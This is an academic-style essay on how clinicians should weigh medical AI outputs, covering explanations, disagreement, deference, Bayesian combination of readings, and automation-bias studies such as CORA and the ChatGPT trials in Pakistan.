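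Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, consider a proposal along these lines, in which a second AI, based on an LLM, writes plausible justifications for the first one's recommendations. They compare it to a doctor who hires a brilliant rhetorician to defend all her decisions. Since he could defend the bad ones equally well, his speeches give her patients no reason to believe that any particular decision is good. (Savulescu is an author of both papers, which pull in different directions here.)

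An LLM's argument for a diagnosis can be useful, even if it is only rhetoric, when it mentions facts that the doctor can check. Suppose an LLM defends a diagnosis of a blood clot in the lungs by pointing to the patient's swollen calf, which the doctor had overlooked. If she looks and the calf is swollen, she has new evidence of a clot, however the LLM arrived at its suggestion. But she should also look for findings that the LLM left out, since a text written to support one diagnosis may omit evidence against it.

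### What a doctor could learn from the model

Lim and colleagues prefer explanations that are faithful to the model, because these reveal reasoning that has a record of accuracy. A doctor can then assess the AI's reasons, much as she would a colleague's, and decide whether they should change her mind. In their example, a doctor plans one treatment and the AI recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, learns that people of that ethnicity are more prone to a certain disease, and changes the treatment. She could have made the same decision by deferring to an opaque tool, but now she also knows something that will help with later patients. Researchers can also learn from such explanations. Lim and colleagues cite a model that linked creatinine, which doctors measure in routine blood tests, to the outcomes of some cardiac arrest patients. That finding led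 to a new score for choosing whom to treat with a heart-lung machine.

They claim only that this is one reason to prefer transparent AI, and that greater accuracy or an emergency can outweigh it. They also leave open whether faithful explanations are possible for the models most worth using.

It can be hard to tell whether an explanation reveals a discovery or a quirk of the data. Lim and colleagues discuss a patient called Hal, for whom an AI recommends palliative care partly because he likes badminton. They suggest that badminton may stand for an active lifestyle, and that his doctor could use it to start a conversation about what he values. The conversation might be worthwhile, but the explanation does not support this reading of badminton, so the doctor would be filling a gap with her own ideas, as she does with a heat map. The asthma rule was also a real pattern in the data, but a doctor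 who concluded from it that asthma protects people against pneumonia would be wrong.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

If critical engagement works, explanations should make doctors better at noticing when the AI is wrong. An early test by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave this little support. They showed 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to assess three possible causes. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if the clinicians also saw explanatory heat maps. The researchers also made some models systematically biased. One, for example, tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them.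 The difference between these two drops was not statistically significant, although the maps could have shown that the model was relying on the wrong features. Lim and colleagues take the result as a reason to design explanations better and train clinicians to use them.

Nagendran and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe for simulated patients. The AI's recommendations influenced the doctors' prescriptions, but adding a simple explanation made no difference. The doctors' opinions of the explanations' usefulness did not match the effect on their prescriptions, so asking clinicians whether they want explanations is a poor way to find out whether explanations help.

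Written explanations from LLMs may be more persuasive than heat maps. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Lay people became more accurate with the explanations when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The physicians benefited in both cases, plausibly because they could check whether the description fitted the skin in the photograph. If so, an explanation that gives a doctor useful evidence can merely persuade her patient. Both groups did worse with a wrong AI if they saw its suggestion first.

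Some experiments outside medicine also suggest that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. Buijsman cites two in which people relied less on wrong answers when given explanations designed for this purpose. In another experiment, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that later became less accurate. Those who had received only answers kept relying on it as much as before, and explanations seemed to reduce this risk.

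### Explaining the decision instead of the output

Buijsman argues against the Validation View that even if good outcomes are what matters, we learn little about them from a tool's accuracy, because a person makes the final decision. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with an AI that was 86% accurate, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job applicants, and those with an AI that was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate. They seem to have made less effort when the AI was better. Neither experiment involved diagnosis, so the figures may not apply to hospitals, but they show that an accurate tool does not guarantee accurate decisions.

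Buijsman doubts that current methods can explain opaque AI. He accepts that his argument from outcomes does not count against an opaque tool that demonstrably improves results. In his view, clinicians must be able to explain the final *decision*. He praises a sepsis system that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best narrow them down, without predicting whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from test results she understands.

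Although Buijsman makes no claims about epistemic justification, this design is good for belief as well as action, because the doctor's grounds are the test results and not the software's output. She still depends on the software, however. If it never suggests the right disease, she may never order the test that would find it, and she will still be able to explain her wrong diagnosis clearly. Buijsman also approves of a Swedish screening scheme in which either the software or a radiologist could send a woman for further tests. If only the software flagged her, nobody can explain the recall without mentioning the software.

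### What a doctor can tell Mary

A patient may want an explanation even if her doctor does not need one. Bjerring and Busch imagine that an opaque system estimates that a woman called Mary has a 92% risk of developing an aggressive breast cancer. The system is more accurate than any human expert, so they think her doctor ought to rely on it. But when Mary asks why her risk is so high, he can only tell her how accurate the system is. Bjerring and Busch conclude that he cannot give her the understanding she needs to make an informed decision.

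Mary may be asking why she should believe the figure. If researchers have found the system to be well calibrated, the doctor has a good answer, which is that about 92 of every 100 women with such a score developed the cancer. Or she may be asking what about her makes cancer so likely. The doctor cannot answer that, but doctors often cannot tell patients why they became ill, and patients still make informed decisions about what to do next.

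Mary's position is harder in a second version of the case, where the system ranks treatments. It ranks the removal of both breasts far above chemotherapy and hormone treatment, but Mary strongly prefers one of the lower-ranked options. She needs to know how much worse her chances would be with that option, which she could learn from good outcome data. She also has reason to ask what the ranking is based on. The developers may have built the system to maximise years of life, while she cares more about quality of life, or very few women like her may have had the treatment she prefers.

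Developers can answer these questions without examining the system's inner workings. Buijsman likewise notes that people can learn a system's goals, performance and biases without having those workings explained. But he adds that this information does little to help anyone challenge an individual decision. If the system has made a mistake about Mary, knowing what its developers wanted it to maximise will not help her doctor find the mistake.

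## What to believe when the clinician and the AI disagree

TORCH's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, which describes an Oxford University research project, gives the example of a 68-year-old who comes to hospital with symptoms that could be from the heart or the stomach. The doctor suspects the stomach and plans an outpatient appointment, but the hospital's software gives a high probability of a heart problem and recommends immediate admission. Software has no opinions, so "disagreement" here means only that its output conflicts with what the doctor believes or plans to do. The conflict may be smaller than it looks. If the "high probability" is 20%, the doctor can accept it, still think the stomach is the more likely cause, and admit the patient to be safe. But if she had put the chance of a heart problem at 2%, she has to decide how much to revise that estimate.

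### Replacing one's own reasons

One view is that the clinician should adopt the software's verdict and set her own reasons aside, provided the software is the better judge. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this *AI preemptionism*. It extends a view that the philosopher Linda Zagzebski and others hold about human experts: an authority's verdict replaces your own reasons instead of being added to them.

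The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose that a doctor and a program each answer a yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients. The program is right for 900 of them and the doctor for 800, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 260 patients, and the program will be right on about 180 of those. If the doctor always adopts the program's answer, she will be right 900 times. If she sides with herself in half of the disagreements, picked at random, she will be right only about 850 times. Giving her own opinion some weight seems to make her less accurate.

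This is convincing if she overrules the program at random, but she may be able to do better. Suppose she overrules it only 60 times, when she has a special reason to, and is right in 40 of those cases. Her total rises to 920. The track-record argument therefore gives her reason to defer when she can't tell which disagreements she is likely to be right about, but it leaves open whether she can sometimes tell.

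Lange argues that the standard objections to preemption are even stronger for AI than for human experts. An authority may have overlooked something the doctor knows, and a program's impressive record can lead her to assume that its output already accounts for her reasons. People can also learn to trust the wrong authorities, and software shows few of the signs, such as hesitation, that help expose a bad human authority. Finally, a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output has no reasons left to think with. A preemptionist can answer this last objection, because a doctor can set her reasons aside without forgetting them. The first is harder to answer because it concerns accuracy, which preemption was supposed to improve.

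### Lange's rule and the evidence the AI lacked

On the *total-evidence view*, the software's verdict is one reason among others, although it may be a weighty one. Lange's version is a rule for systems that have earned the status of an authority. The clinician defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders her deference in any of four situations:

- **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the domain in which the system was validated, as when a clinic uses a tool tested on women over 50 for a woman of 35.
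- **Signs of unreliability.** There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **Conflicting authority.** A comparably reliable person or AI system reaches a different verdict.
- **Novel evidence.** The clinician has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This view is closer to preemption than the name "total evidence" suggests. Lange says that the clinician should integrate the output with her own reasons, but if none of the four grounds applies, the clinician defers. Her own reading of the scan then carries no weight, unless she is herself a "comparably reliable" authority. If she is, the third ground applies every time she disagrees with the software, so the default of deferring rarely matters.

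The fourth ground has a similar problem. Clinicians nearly always have some information that the system wasn't given. A program that reads mammograms may receive only the images, while the radiologist may also have the patient's notes. Taken literally, the rule would let the radiologist decline to defer to almost any flag.

As with explanations, information the program lacked is a reason to doubt its flag only to the extent that it is more common with false flags than with correct ones. Suppose the notes show that the marked area is the scar of an old operation. If 20% of false flags and 1% of correct ones fall on an old scar, the scar divides the odds of cancer by 20, and a 15% chance becomes about 1%. If the notes show only that the woman feels well, the chance stays about the same, because nearly all women who come for screening feel well, including those with cancer.

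The same test can also support the software. If the notes mention a lump that the program had no record of, the radiologist should take the flag more seriously. A clinician who looks for evidence the software lacked only when she wants to overrule it will overrule it too often, even if each of her reasons is good.

A clinician who withholds deference still has to weigh the AI's output against everything else she knows, rather than overrule it. Lange's rule doesn't tell her how to do that. Lange expects few current systems to qualify as authorities, though narrow medical imaging tools come close after rigorous clinical validation.

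### Combining a normal reading with a flag

She can do the weighing for the flagged mammogram with arithmetic. A *likelihood ratio* is how many times as common a result is among people with a disease as among people without it. The software's flag has a likelihood ratio of 18, so it multiplies the odds of cancer by 18. Suppose this radiologist has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which makes her a little quicker to suspect cancer than the radiologists in the earlier example. She reads 20% of cancers and 90% of healthy scans as normal, so the likelihood ratio of a normal reading is 20/90, or about 0.22.

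If her mistakes and the software's are independent, she can multiply the two ratios. Together, the flag and the normal reading multiply the odds of cancer by 4. The result depends on how likely cancer was to begin with:

| Evidence | Chance of cancer, starting from 1% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal reading alone | 0.2% | 2% |
| Flag alone | 15% | 67% |
| Both, with independent mistakes | 4% | 31% |
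| Both, if the software catches only 60% of the cancers she misses | 3% | 23% |

The software is better than the radiologist on both measures, so the track-record argument ought to apply. A preemptionist would have the radiologist discard her own reading and use the second row. If a woman's initial probability of cancer was 10%, the radiologist would then think cancer more likely than not, although the evidence as a whole puts the probability below one in three.

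The software's overall record is misleading because it covers very different kinds of disagreement. With a starting chance of 1%, the software correctly classifies 95% of all women and is right in about 68% of its disagreements with this radiologist. But when it flags a scan that she has read as normal, it is right only 4% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements it gets right involve healthy women whom it cleared and she would have recalled. A preemptionist could sensibly reply that the relevant record is the one for flags on scans she has read as normal, but using that record means treating her reading as evidence again.

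The last row of the table allows for faint tumours that both she and the software tend to miss. If the software flags only 60% of the cancers she misses, and still flags 5% of the healthy women she clears, the likelihood ratio of its flag falls from 18 to 12. Shared false alarms have the opposite effect, because the software then flags fewer of the healthy women she clears. If it flagged 4% of those women and 90% of the cancers she misses, the ratio would rise to 22.5, and the chance of cancer would be about 5% or 36%, depending on the chance before the flag.

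A hospital can't work out from sensitivity and specificity how far the clinician's and the software's mistakes overlap, so it has to measure the overlap. It could collect scans that were read as normal from patients later found to have cancer, and count how many the software flags. The Aberdeen study came close to measuring the final probability directly, since about one in 122 of the women its software flagged after two people had cleared them turned out to have cancer. In the invented case, the overlap doesn't change what to do if the threshold for recall is 10%, because both estimates are below it for the woman who started at 1% and above it for the woman who started at 10%.

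### Whether software can be an authority or a peer

Preemption assumes that software can be an epistemic authority. Lange adopts Christoph Jäger's definition, on which an authority must be in a much better position than you to reach some goal, such as true beliefs in a certain field. You must also correctly believe that it is able and prepared to help you reach that goal. Rico Hauswald takes a functional view, on which an authority needs to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Lange cites Hauswald's work to support the idea that some AI systems qualify.

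Others think that people need not defer to an AI just because it is right more often. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, so their accuracy does not oblige people to rely on them. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the knower's intellectual abilities and character. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that LLMs cannot be authorities if they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. According to *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, medicine's authority comes from a scientific method that looks for causes, while AI provides correlations and should therefore remain a tool.

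The argument from causes is stronger for treatment than for diagnosis. A flag only has to correlate with cancer to be good evidence of it, but a doctor who chooses a treatment based on a mere correlation may repeat the mistake about asthma and pneumonia. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) suggests that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task if people understand well enough what it can and cannot do. This condition is more practical, and a radiologist can meet it more easily with a mammogram reader than with an LLM, which will discuss almost any illness.

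The radiologist's calculation is the same whether she calls the software an authority or an instrument, unless calling it an authority lets her ignore other evidence. It does on the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition, under which an authority's statement is a reason to disregard whatever else you know about the question. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, reject this kind of authority for both AI and clinicians. They argue that most AI outputs need to be weighed with other findings, and that a clinician who counts as the authority can just as easily ignore a useful output.

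The software may be the clinician's *peer*, meaning that it is about as competent and has the same evidence. Epistemologists disagree about what to do when a peer reaches a different conclusion. On the *equal weight view*, the clinician should become less confident, because the peer is equally likely to be right. On the *steadfast view*, the clinician may keep the original opinion. As Pozzi and colleagues recount, Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens applied this debate to a dermatologist and an algorithm that reach different diagnoses with similar confidence. Grote and Berens thought the dermatologist would find it hard to weigh the algorithm's answer without knowing how the algorithm reached it. They still found deferring reasonable, since the algorithm had probably learned from several experts.

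Giving the clinician's and the algorithm's opposing opinions equal weight leaves the diagnosis undecided, so it would not by itself justify deferring to the algorithm. The case for deferring depends on the experts who labelled the algorithm's data, and is only as good as their labels. Equal confidence on both sides also means little if the algorithm is badly calibrated.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a *peer model* that adds the clinician's and the algorithm's probabilities and rescales them, which amounts to averaging. If the clinician gives one diagnosis 80% and the algorithm gives it 20%, the average is 50%, which seems fair. But when they independently favor the same diagnosis, the average is too low. Suppose that two diagnoses were equally likely at first, and that the clinician and the algorithm then independently arrive at 80% for the same one.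 The average is still 80%, but two independent pieces of evidence of that strength should raise the probability to 94%. Averaging is more accurate when both have relied on the same features of the same photograph, because the second opinion then adds little.

Clinicians disagree about how expert the software is. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about AI for detecting melanoma, some compared consulting the AI to asking a more expert colleague, and others to asking a peer or a "less expert colleague". Some experienced clinicians consulted it only when they were still unsure after using their own judgement. Those cases are likely to be harder than the average case in a validation study, so the software's general accuracy may be a poor guide to its performance on them.

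### Asking another doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, deny that software can be a peer. When two doctors disagree, they can exchange reasons until one convinces the other or both see that they need more tests. A doctor can't do this with a diagnostic program, because it neither gives reasons nor responds to hers, yet she shouldn't ignore its output. Kempt and Nagel therefore propose a *rule of disagreement*, under which she can go ahead if the software confirms her diagnosis but must ask another doctor if it contradicts her.

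They wrote before LLMs that can discuss cases were widely available. A doctor can now give such a model her reasons, and it may change its answer, but that may not be an exchange of reasons in their sense. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that generative systems have no internal place where claims can be tested, withdrawn or defended. Since an LLM's answers can change with the wording of a prompt, a change to match the doctor's view is evidence for that view only if the LLM makes such changes more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

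Kempt and Nagel are mainly concerned with responsibility. They imagine a doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees with her but dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think she may not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer answer for it. But his death doesn't make the diagnosis any less likely to be true, and she could take responsibility for it herself. The example therefore supports a rule about who must answer for a decision better than it supports a rule about what to believe.

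The rule is still a good way to gather evidence. After the first radiologist's normal reading and the software's flag, the woman's chance of cancer has risen from 1% to 4%. It rises to 24% if a second radiologist with the same error rates also finds the scan suspicious, and falls to just under 1% if the second reading is normal. These figures assume that the second radiologist's mistakes are independent too, which is optimistic for two people with the same training.

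Jongsma and Sand (2022) object in their reply, *Agree to disagree*, to the idea that agreement needs no further justification. A doctor and a program may give the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence, and both may be wrong. Jongsma and Sand argue that if a second human opinion is necessary when the two disagree, it is also necessary when they agree, and the software will then save no time. Pozzi and colleagues add the danger of *false confirmation*, in which software repeats a doctor's mistake and makes her more confident in it.

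The mammogram figures support part of this objection, because the value of agreement does depend on how far the mistakes overlap. If 10,000 women start with a 1% chance of cancer and the mistakes are independent, the radiologist and the software will both clear about 8,470 of them, including two with cancer. If the software catches only 60% of the cancers she misses, they will both clear eight women with cancer. But even then, only about one in 1,060 of the women they both clear has cancer, so agreement is still much more reassuring than any disagreement. Kempt and Nagel's rule would send about 1,400 scans to another radiologist, whereas treating agreement and disagreement alike would send all 10,000. In screening, at least, it seems reasonable to treat them differently, provided the hospital samples some of the agreed cases to find out how often both are wrong.

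It also matters whether the doctor or the software diagnoses first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel worry that doctors will let the software diagnose first and then find reasons for its diagnosis. The doctor's agreement would then add little evidence, and the rule would never call for a second doctor. They suggest software that responds only after the doctor has given a diagnosis.

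Pozzi and colleagues doubt that any standard protocol can handle every disagreement. In their example, a 75-year-old with a history of bleeding has a small clot in the lungs. An imaginary program recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while Dr Parker prefers to monitor the patient without drugs. Waiting for a second opinion could be dangerous, and the second doctor might suggest a third option. Both recommendations assume that there is a clot, but they may be based on different information about the patient or on different weights for the risk of bleeding. Dr Parker knows, for instance, that the patient fears bleeding because of earlier experiences with blood thinners.

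This is a good reason to find out what a disagreement is about before trying to settle it. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that Dr Parker might choose a short course of blood thinners, which takes the program's output into account without simply following it. A compromise may be wise, but it needs its own evidence, because a short course could be worse than either original plan if it carries most of the bleeding risk and gives little protection against another clot.

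### A risk score against a patient's own account

Sometimes the patient contradicts the software too. Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, discusses NarxCare, which American doctors and pharmacists use to estimate how likely someone is to misuse opioid painkillers. Its scores depend partly on how many doctors a patient has consulted, how far she travels to a doctor or pharmacy, and whether she has a history of sexual abuse. Its maker doesn't disclose where the data come from, so outsiders can't validate the scores.

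A woman called Kathryn took opioids for the severe pain of endometriosis. A hospital treating her pain sent her home after a couple of days without explanation, and her gynaecologist stopped seeing her because of a high score. Kathryn worked out that the score was probably caused by the strong medicines her sick pets needed, but she couldn't get her record corrected.

Lange's second and fourth grounds for not deferring seem to apply. A patient may see several doctors because she is seriously ill, or travel a long way because she lives in the country, so the score will tend to be wrong about recognisable groups of people. Kathryn also had evidence that the system apparently lacked. A bare denial would have been weak evidence, since patients who misuse opioids deny it too. But a doctor could check her explanation by phoning the vet, and if it was true, it would undercut the score.

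The doctor has to hear the patient's explanation first, and the score can make that harder. Pozzi quotes one doctor who would tell patients who seemed to be lying, "It seems like you haven't been very honest with me". If a doctor disbelieves a patient's explanation because of her score, and then concludes that the score must be right because she has no believable explanation, he has counted the score twice. Pozzi herself objects that the system imposes its own meaning of "high risk", which neither patient nor doctor can contest. She considers this a case of *hermeneutical injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for the wrong done to people when the available concepts keep them from making sense of their own experience.

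Doctors may go along with a score they don't believe. The company says its scores should not be the sole reason for refusing a prescription, but doctors who prescribe to flagged patients risk being labelled overprescribers and even losing their licences. *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications* (Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven, 2025) describes how reliance on software can turn into an obligation to obey it. A clinician is in *harmful epistemic dependence* when she can't assess an output on the spot and is therefore morally obliged to comply, because she couldn't justify the risk of not complying.

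A nurse may get a sepsis alarm for a patient who looks well to her and be unable to find out what triggered it. If she ignored it and the patient died, she would have nothing to say in her defence. She may be right to call the doctor, but her obligation to act on the alarm gives her no additional reason to believe that the patient has sepsis. If she writes "suspected sepsis" in the record, a colleague may later mistake this for her own judgement and count it as evidence in addition to the alarm. Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven look for a remedy in the design of clinicians' digital environment. It might help this nurse if the alarm showed which measurements had triggered it, so that she could repeat them, and if the record kept the software's warning separate from her own observations.

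## The competence a clinician needs to rely on AI advice

A nurse who gets an unexplained sepsis alarm can do little but obey it, because she has no way of telling whether it is right. To do better, a clinician has to be able to diagnose patients without the software. She also has to know what the software is for, whom its developers tested it on and how it tends to fail. Finally, she has to be able to tell good advice from bad in the case at hand, which takes more than diagnostic skill and knowledge of the software. A radiologist may read scans very well and know that her software misses one cancer in ten, but still be unable to tell whether it has missed one in a particular scan.

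Sand, Duran and Jongsma (2021), in *Responsibility beyond design*, found that a standard list of ten tasks for trainee radiologists left out technical skills, and proposed six additions. They say doctors should understand the data that goes into a system, know what range of outputs is reasonable, and remember that most systems look for a single disease, so a clear result does not mean the patient is healthy. Doctors should also watch for changes in accuracy, tell patients how uncertain a result is, and notice when their own skills are fading. Their example of an unreasonable output is a diagnosis of prostate cancer from a brain scan. They admit that this is exaggerated, and it makes recognizing a wrong output look easier than it is. A system can also mistake a melanoma for a harmless mole, and that output would seem reasonable.

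Clinicians' impressions of a system may not closely match its test results either. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians scored and ranked analyses of nine cases, written by doctors and LLMs. They rated models with higher benchmark scores as more capable, but their ratings rose less and less as benchmark scores increased. Benchmarks consist largely of exam-style questions and may not measure what matters in a clinic, so the physicians weren't necessarily mistaken. But a doctor who relies on her impressions might hardly notice if her hospital replaced a very good model with a merely good one.

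### Credit for a correct diagnosis

Suppose software that identifies skin conditions is right in 85 of 100 cases, and a doctor always copies its answer. Most of her diagnoses are true, and on a simple reliabilist view they are justified. Virtue epistemologists would also ask whether they are true because of anything she did. Ernest Sosa, interviewed by Marshall (2016) in *The Virtue Epistemologists*, calls an attempt *apt* if its success manifests the person's competence. A belief is therefore apt if it is true because of the believer's competence.

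Sosa quotes Aristotle's remark that people can produce something grammatical by chance or under someone else's supervision, but are proficient only if they produce it from their own knowledge of grammar. By this standard, the doctor who copies the software's diagnosis is not a proficient diagnostician, because her success comes from the software and the people who built it.

However, the doctor may have a different competence, that of judging whether to trust the advice. A visitor who asks a local for directions knows the way afterwards. The local deserves most of the credit, but the visitor had to choose someone likely to know and notice if the answer made no sense. Similarly, a doctor may rely on the software because she knows it did well on patients like hers, and she may be ready to reject an absurd answer. Her belief is then true partly because of her own competence. If she would have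 accepted any answer from the software, she deserves hardly any credit.

Sosa's example is a huntress, Diana, who has to choose her shots as well as aim them. If she is drunk and shoots at a distant animal in the dark, she may still hit it through skill, but she chose the shot badly. For Sosa, the best kind of knowledge requires competence in both choosing and aiming. A doctor who uses diagnostic software leaves much of the diagnosis to it, so her main job is to judge when to rely on it. If she uses an app to diagnose a rash when its developers tested it only on moles, she has chosen badly even if the app is right. Sometimes the competent choice is not to shoot, which for a doctor means suspending judgement and perhaps ordering a biopsy. But Sosa also points out that an archer who shot only at targets a foot away would have an unimpressive competence, however rarely she missed. A doctor's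 competence in relying on software is similarly unimpressive if she accepts its answer only when it matches her own.

Who deserves credit for a correct diagnosis matters even to patients who care only that it is correct, because credit depends on what the doctor would have done if the software had been wrong. The doctor who copies the software repeats all 15 of its mistakes, so a hospital that relies on her to catch them has no safeguard against them.

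### Adopting right advice and resisting wrong advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act accordingly. Researchers have often measured this by counting the times people follow correct advice and ignore incorrect advice. *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that researchers can't use such counts to tell good judgement from coincidence. If the software correctly suggests eczema to a doctor who already had that diagnosis in mind, she appears to be following good advice, but she would have diagnosed eczema anyway.

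Schemmer and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by counting only the cases in which advice could make a difference. Each person answers, sees the AI's advice and answers again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their two measures:

- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person ends up right, out of those in which she was wrong at first and the AI was right.
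- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person ends up right, out of those in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a doctor and the skin software assess the same 100 patients, and the doctor has a RAIR of 0.6 and an RSR of 0.5. Suppose also that she changes her answer only when the software disagrees with her, and that any case they both get wrong stays wrong.

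| First answers | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | 65 |
| Only the software right | 20 | 12 |
| Only the doctor right | 8 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 81 |

The doctor alone would have got 73 right and the software alone 85. With the software's help she gets 81, which is better than she would have done alone but worse than if she had always followed its advice. According to *Explain To Decide*, Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone. This doctor doesn't meet that standard. Even if she resisted bad advice every time, giving her an RSR of 1, she would only tie with the software at 85, because she would still reject good advice in eight cases.

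A doctor who uses her own judgement can therefore deserve more credit than one who copies the software, even if she is right less often. Her judgement is also worth more if the software gets worse. Suppose that after a bad update, the doctor and the software are both right in 51 of 100 cases, only the software is right in 15, only the doctor in 22, and neither in 12. A doctor who copies the software now gets 66 right. A doctor who uses her own judgement, with the same two rates as before, gets 71, although she would have got 73 without the software.

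RAIR and RSR work much like sensitivity and specificity, with the doctor as a test for good advice. Either rate is easy to maximise alone, because a doctor who always switches to the software's answer has a RAIR of 1 and one who never switches has an RSR of 1. A doctor who used a weighted coin to switch in 60% of disagreements would have a RAIR of 0.6 and an RSR of 0.4. A doctor is telling good advice from bad only if the two rates add up to more than 1. The doctor in the example scores 1.1, barely above the coin's total of 1.

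Starke, Drogt and Jongsma, in *Computer Says*, recommend *epistemic humility*, a readiness to acknowledge the limits of one's knowledge, but insist that it must go with competence. RAIR and RSR help to show why. A doctor who doubts herself more will switch to the AI's advice more often, which tends to raise her RAIR and lower her RSR. If she doubts the software more, she will switch less often, which tends to have the opposite effect. To raise both, she has to get better at telling whether she or the software is wrong in a given case.

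### Citations that seem to support an answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both rates among 46 physicians who work in dermatology. They built a system called CORA, in which an LLM searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, answers a question, and shows the passages it used. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw CORA's choice and its passages, judged whether each passage supported that choice, and kept or changed their own answer. The invitation did not mention that CORA was sometimes wrong.

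The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The RAIR was 64.3% and the RSR 64.6%, so the physicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent. But the study's counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians, like the doctor in the example, would have scored higher by always copying its answers.

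The rates looked very different when Chanda and colleagues separated the decisions by whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

| | Some passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong one (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a right answer against CORA's wrong one (RSR) | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

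Chanda and colleagues see this as a safety risk, because a citation can make a wrong answer look well founded. A passage may be about the right disease or drug without containing anything that shows the answer is correct. Physicians who thought a passage supported CORA's answer switched in 77% of the cases where CORA was right and 65% of those where it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished between good and bad advice.

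Deferring more when a passage seemed supportive was still reasonable. Among the disagreements in the table, CORA was right in 121 of 144 with apparent support and 50 of 75 without it. Physicians failed to adopt CORA's right answer 61 times, but gave up their own right answer for CORA's wrong one only 17 times. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the "false reliance" in the title is the smaller problem.

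The word "lead" in the title is also too strong, because the study did not randomise the citations and the physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have been readier to find support for CORA's. The figures for resistance come from only 48 decisions, and the true rate with apparent support could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may be due to a second look. The questions also favoured CORA, because the researchers drew them from the 45% for which its search had found material it classed as sufficient.

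### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Pure automation bias would give a RAIR near 1 and an RSR near 0. The physicians who used CORA were far from that extreme, but other experiments have found more deference. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists scored mammograms for suspicion of cancer after seeing an AI's suggestion. The least experienced radiologists gave the right score about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Diagnostic skill therefore seems to reduce automation bias considerably, but far from completely.

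*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could optionally consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

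Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the correct recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole gap comes from the three flawed cases, where it must have been about 28 points. Not all of this is automation bias, because the other group had good advice on those three cases and would probably have scored higher even if nobody had believed the planted errors. A third group without ChatGPT would have shown how much harm the errors did, and first answers from each physician would have made it possible to calculate an RSR.

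The same research group then tried to reduce the problem. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three LLMs of different families. Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 points higher than those without them, although the benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

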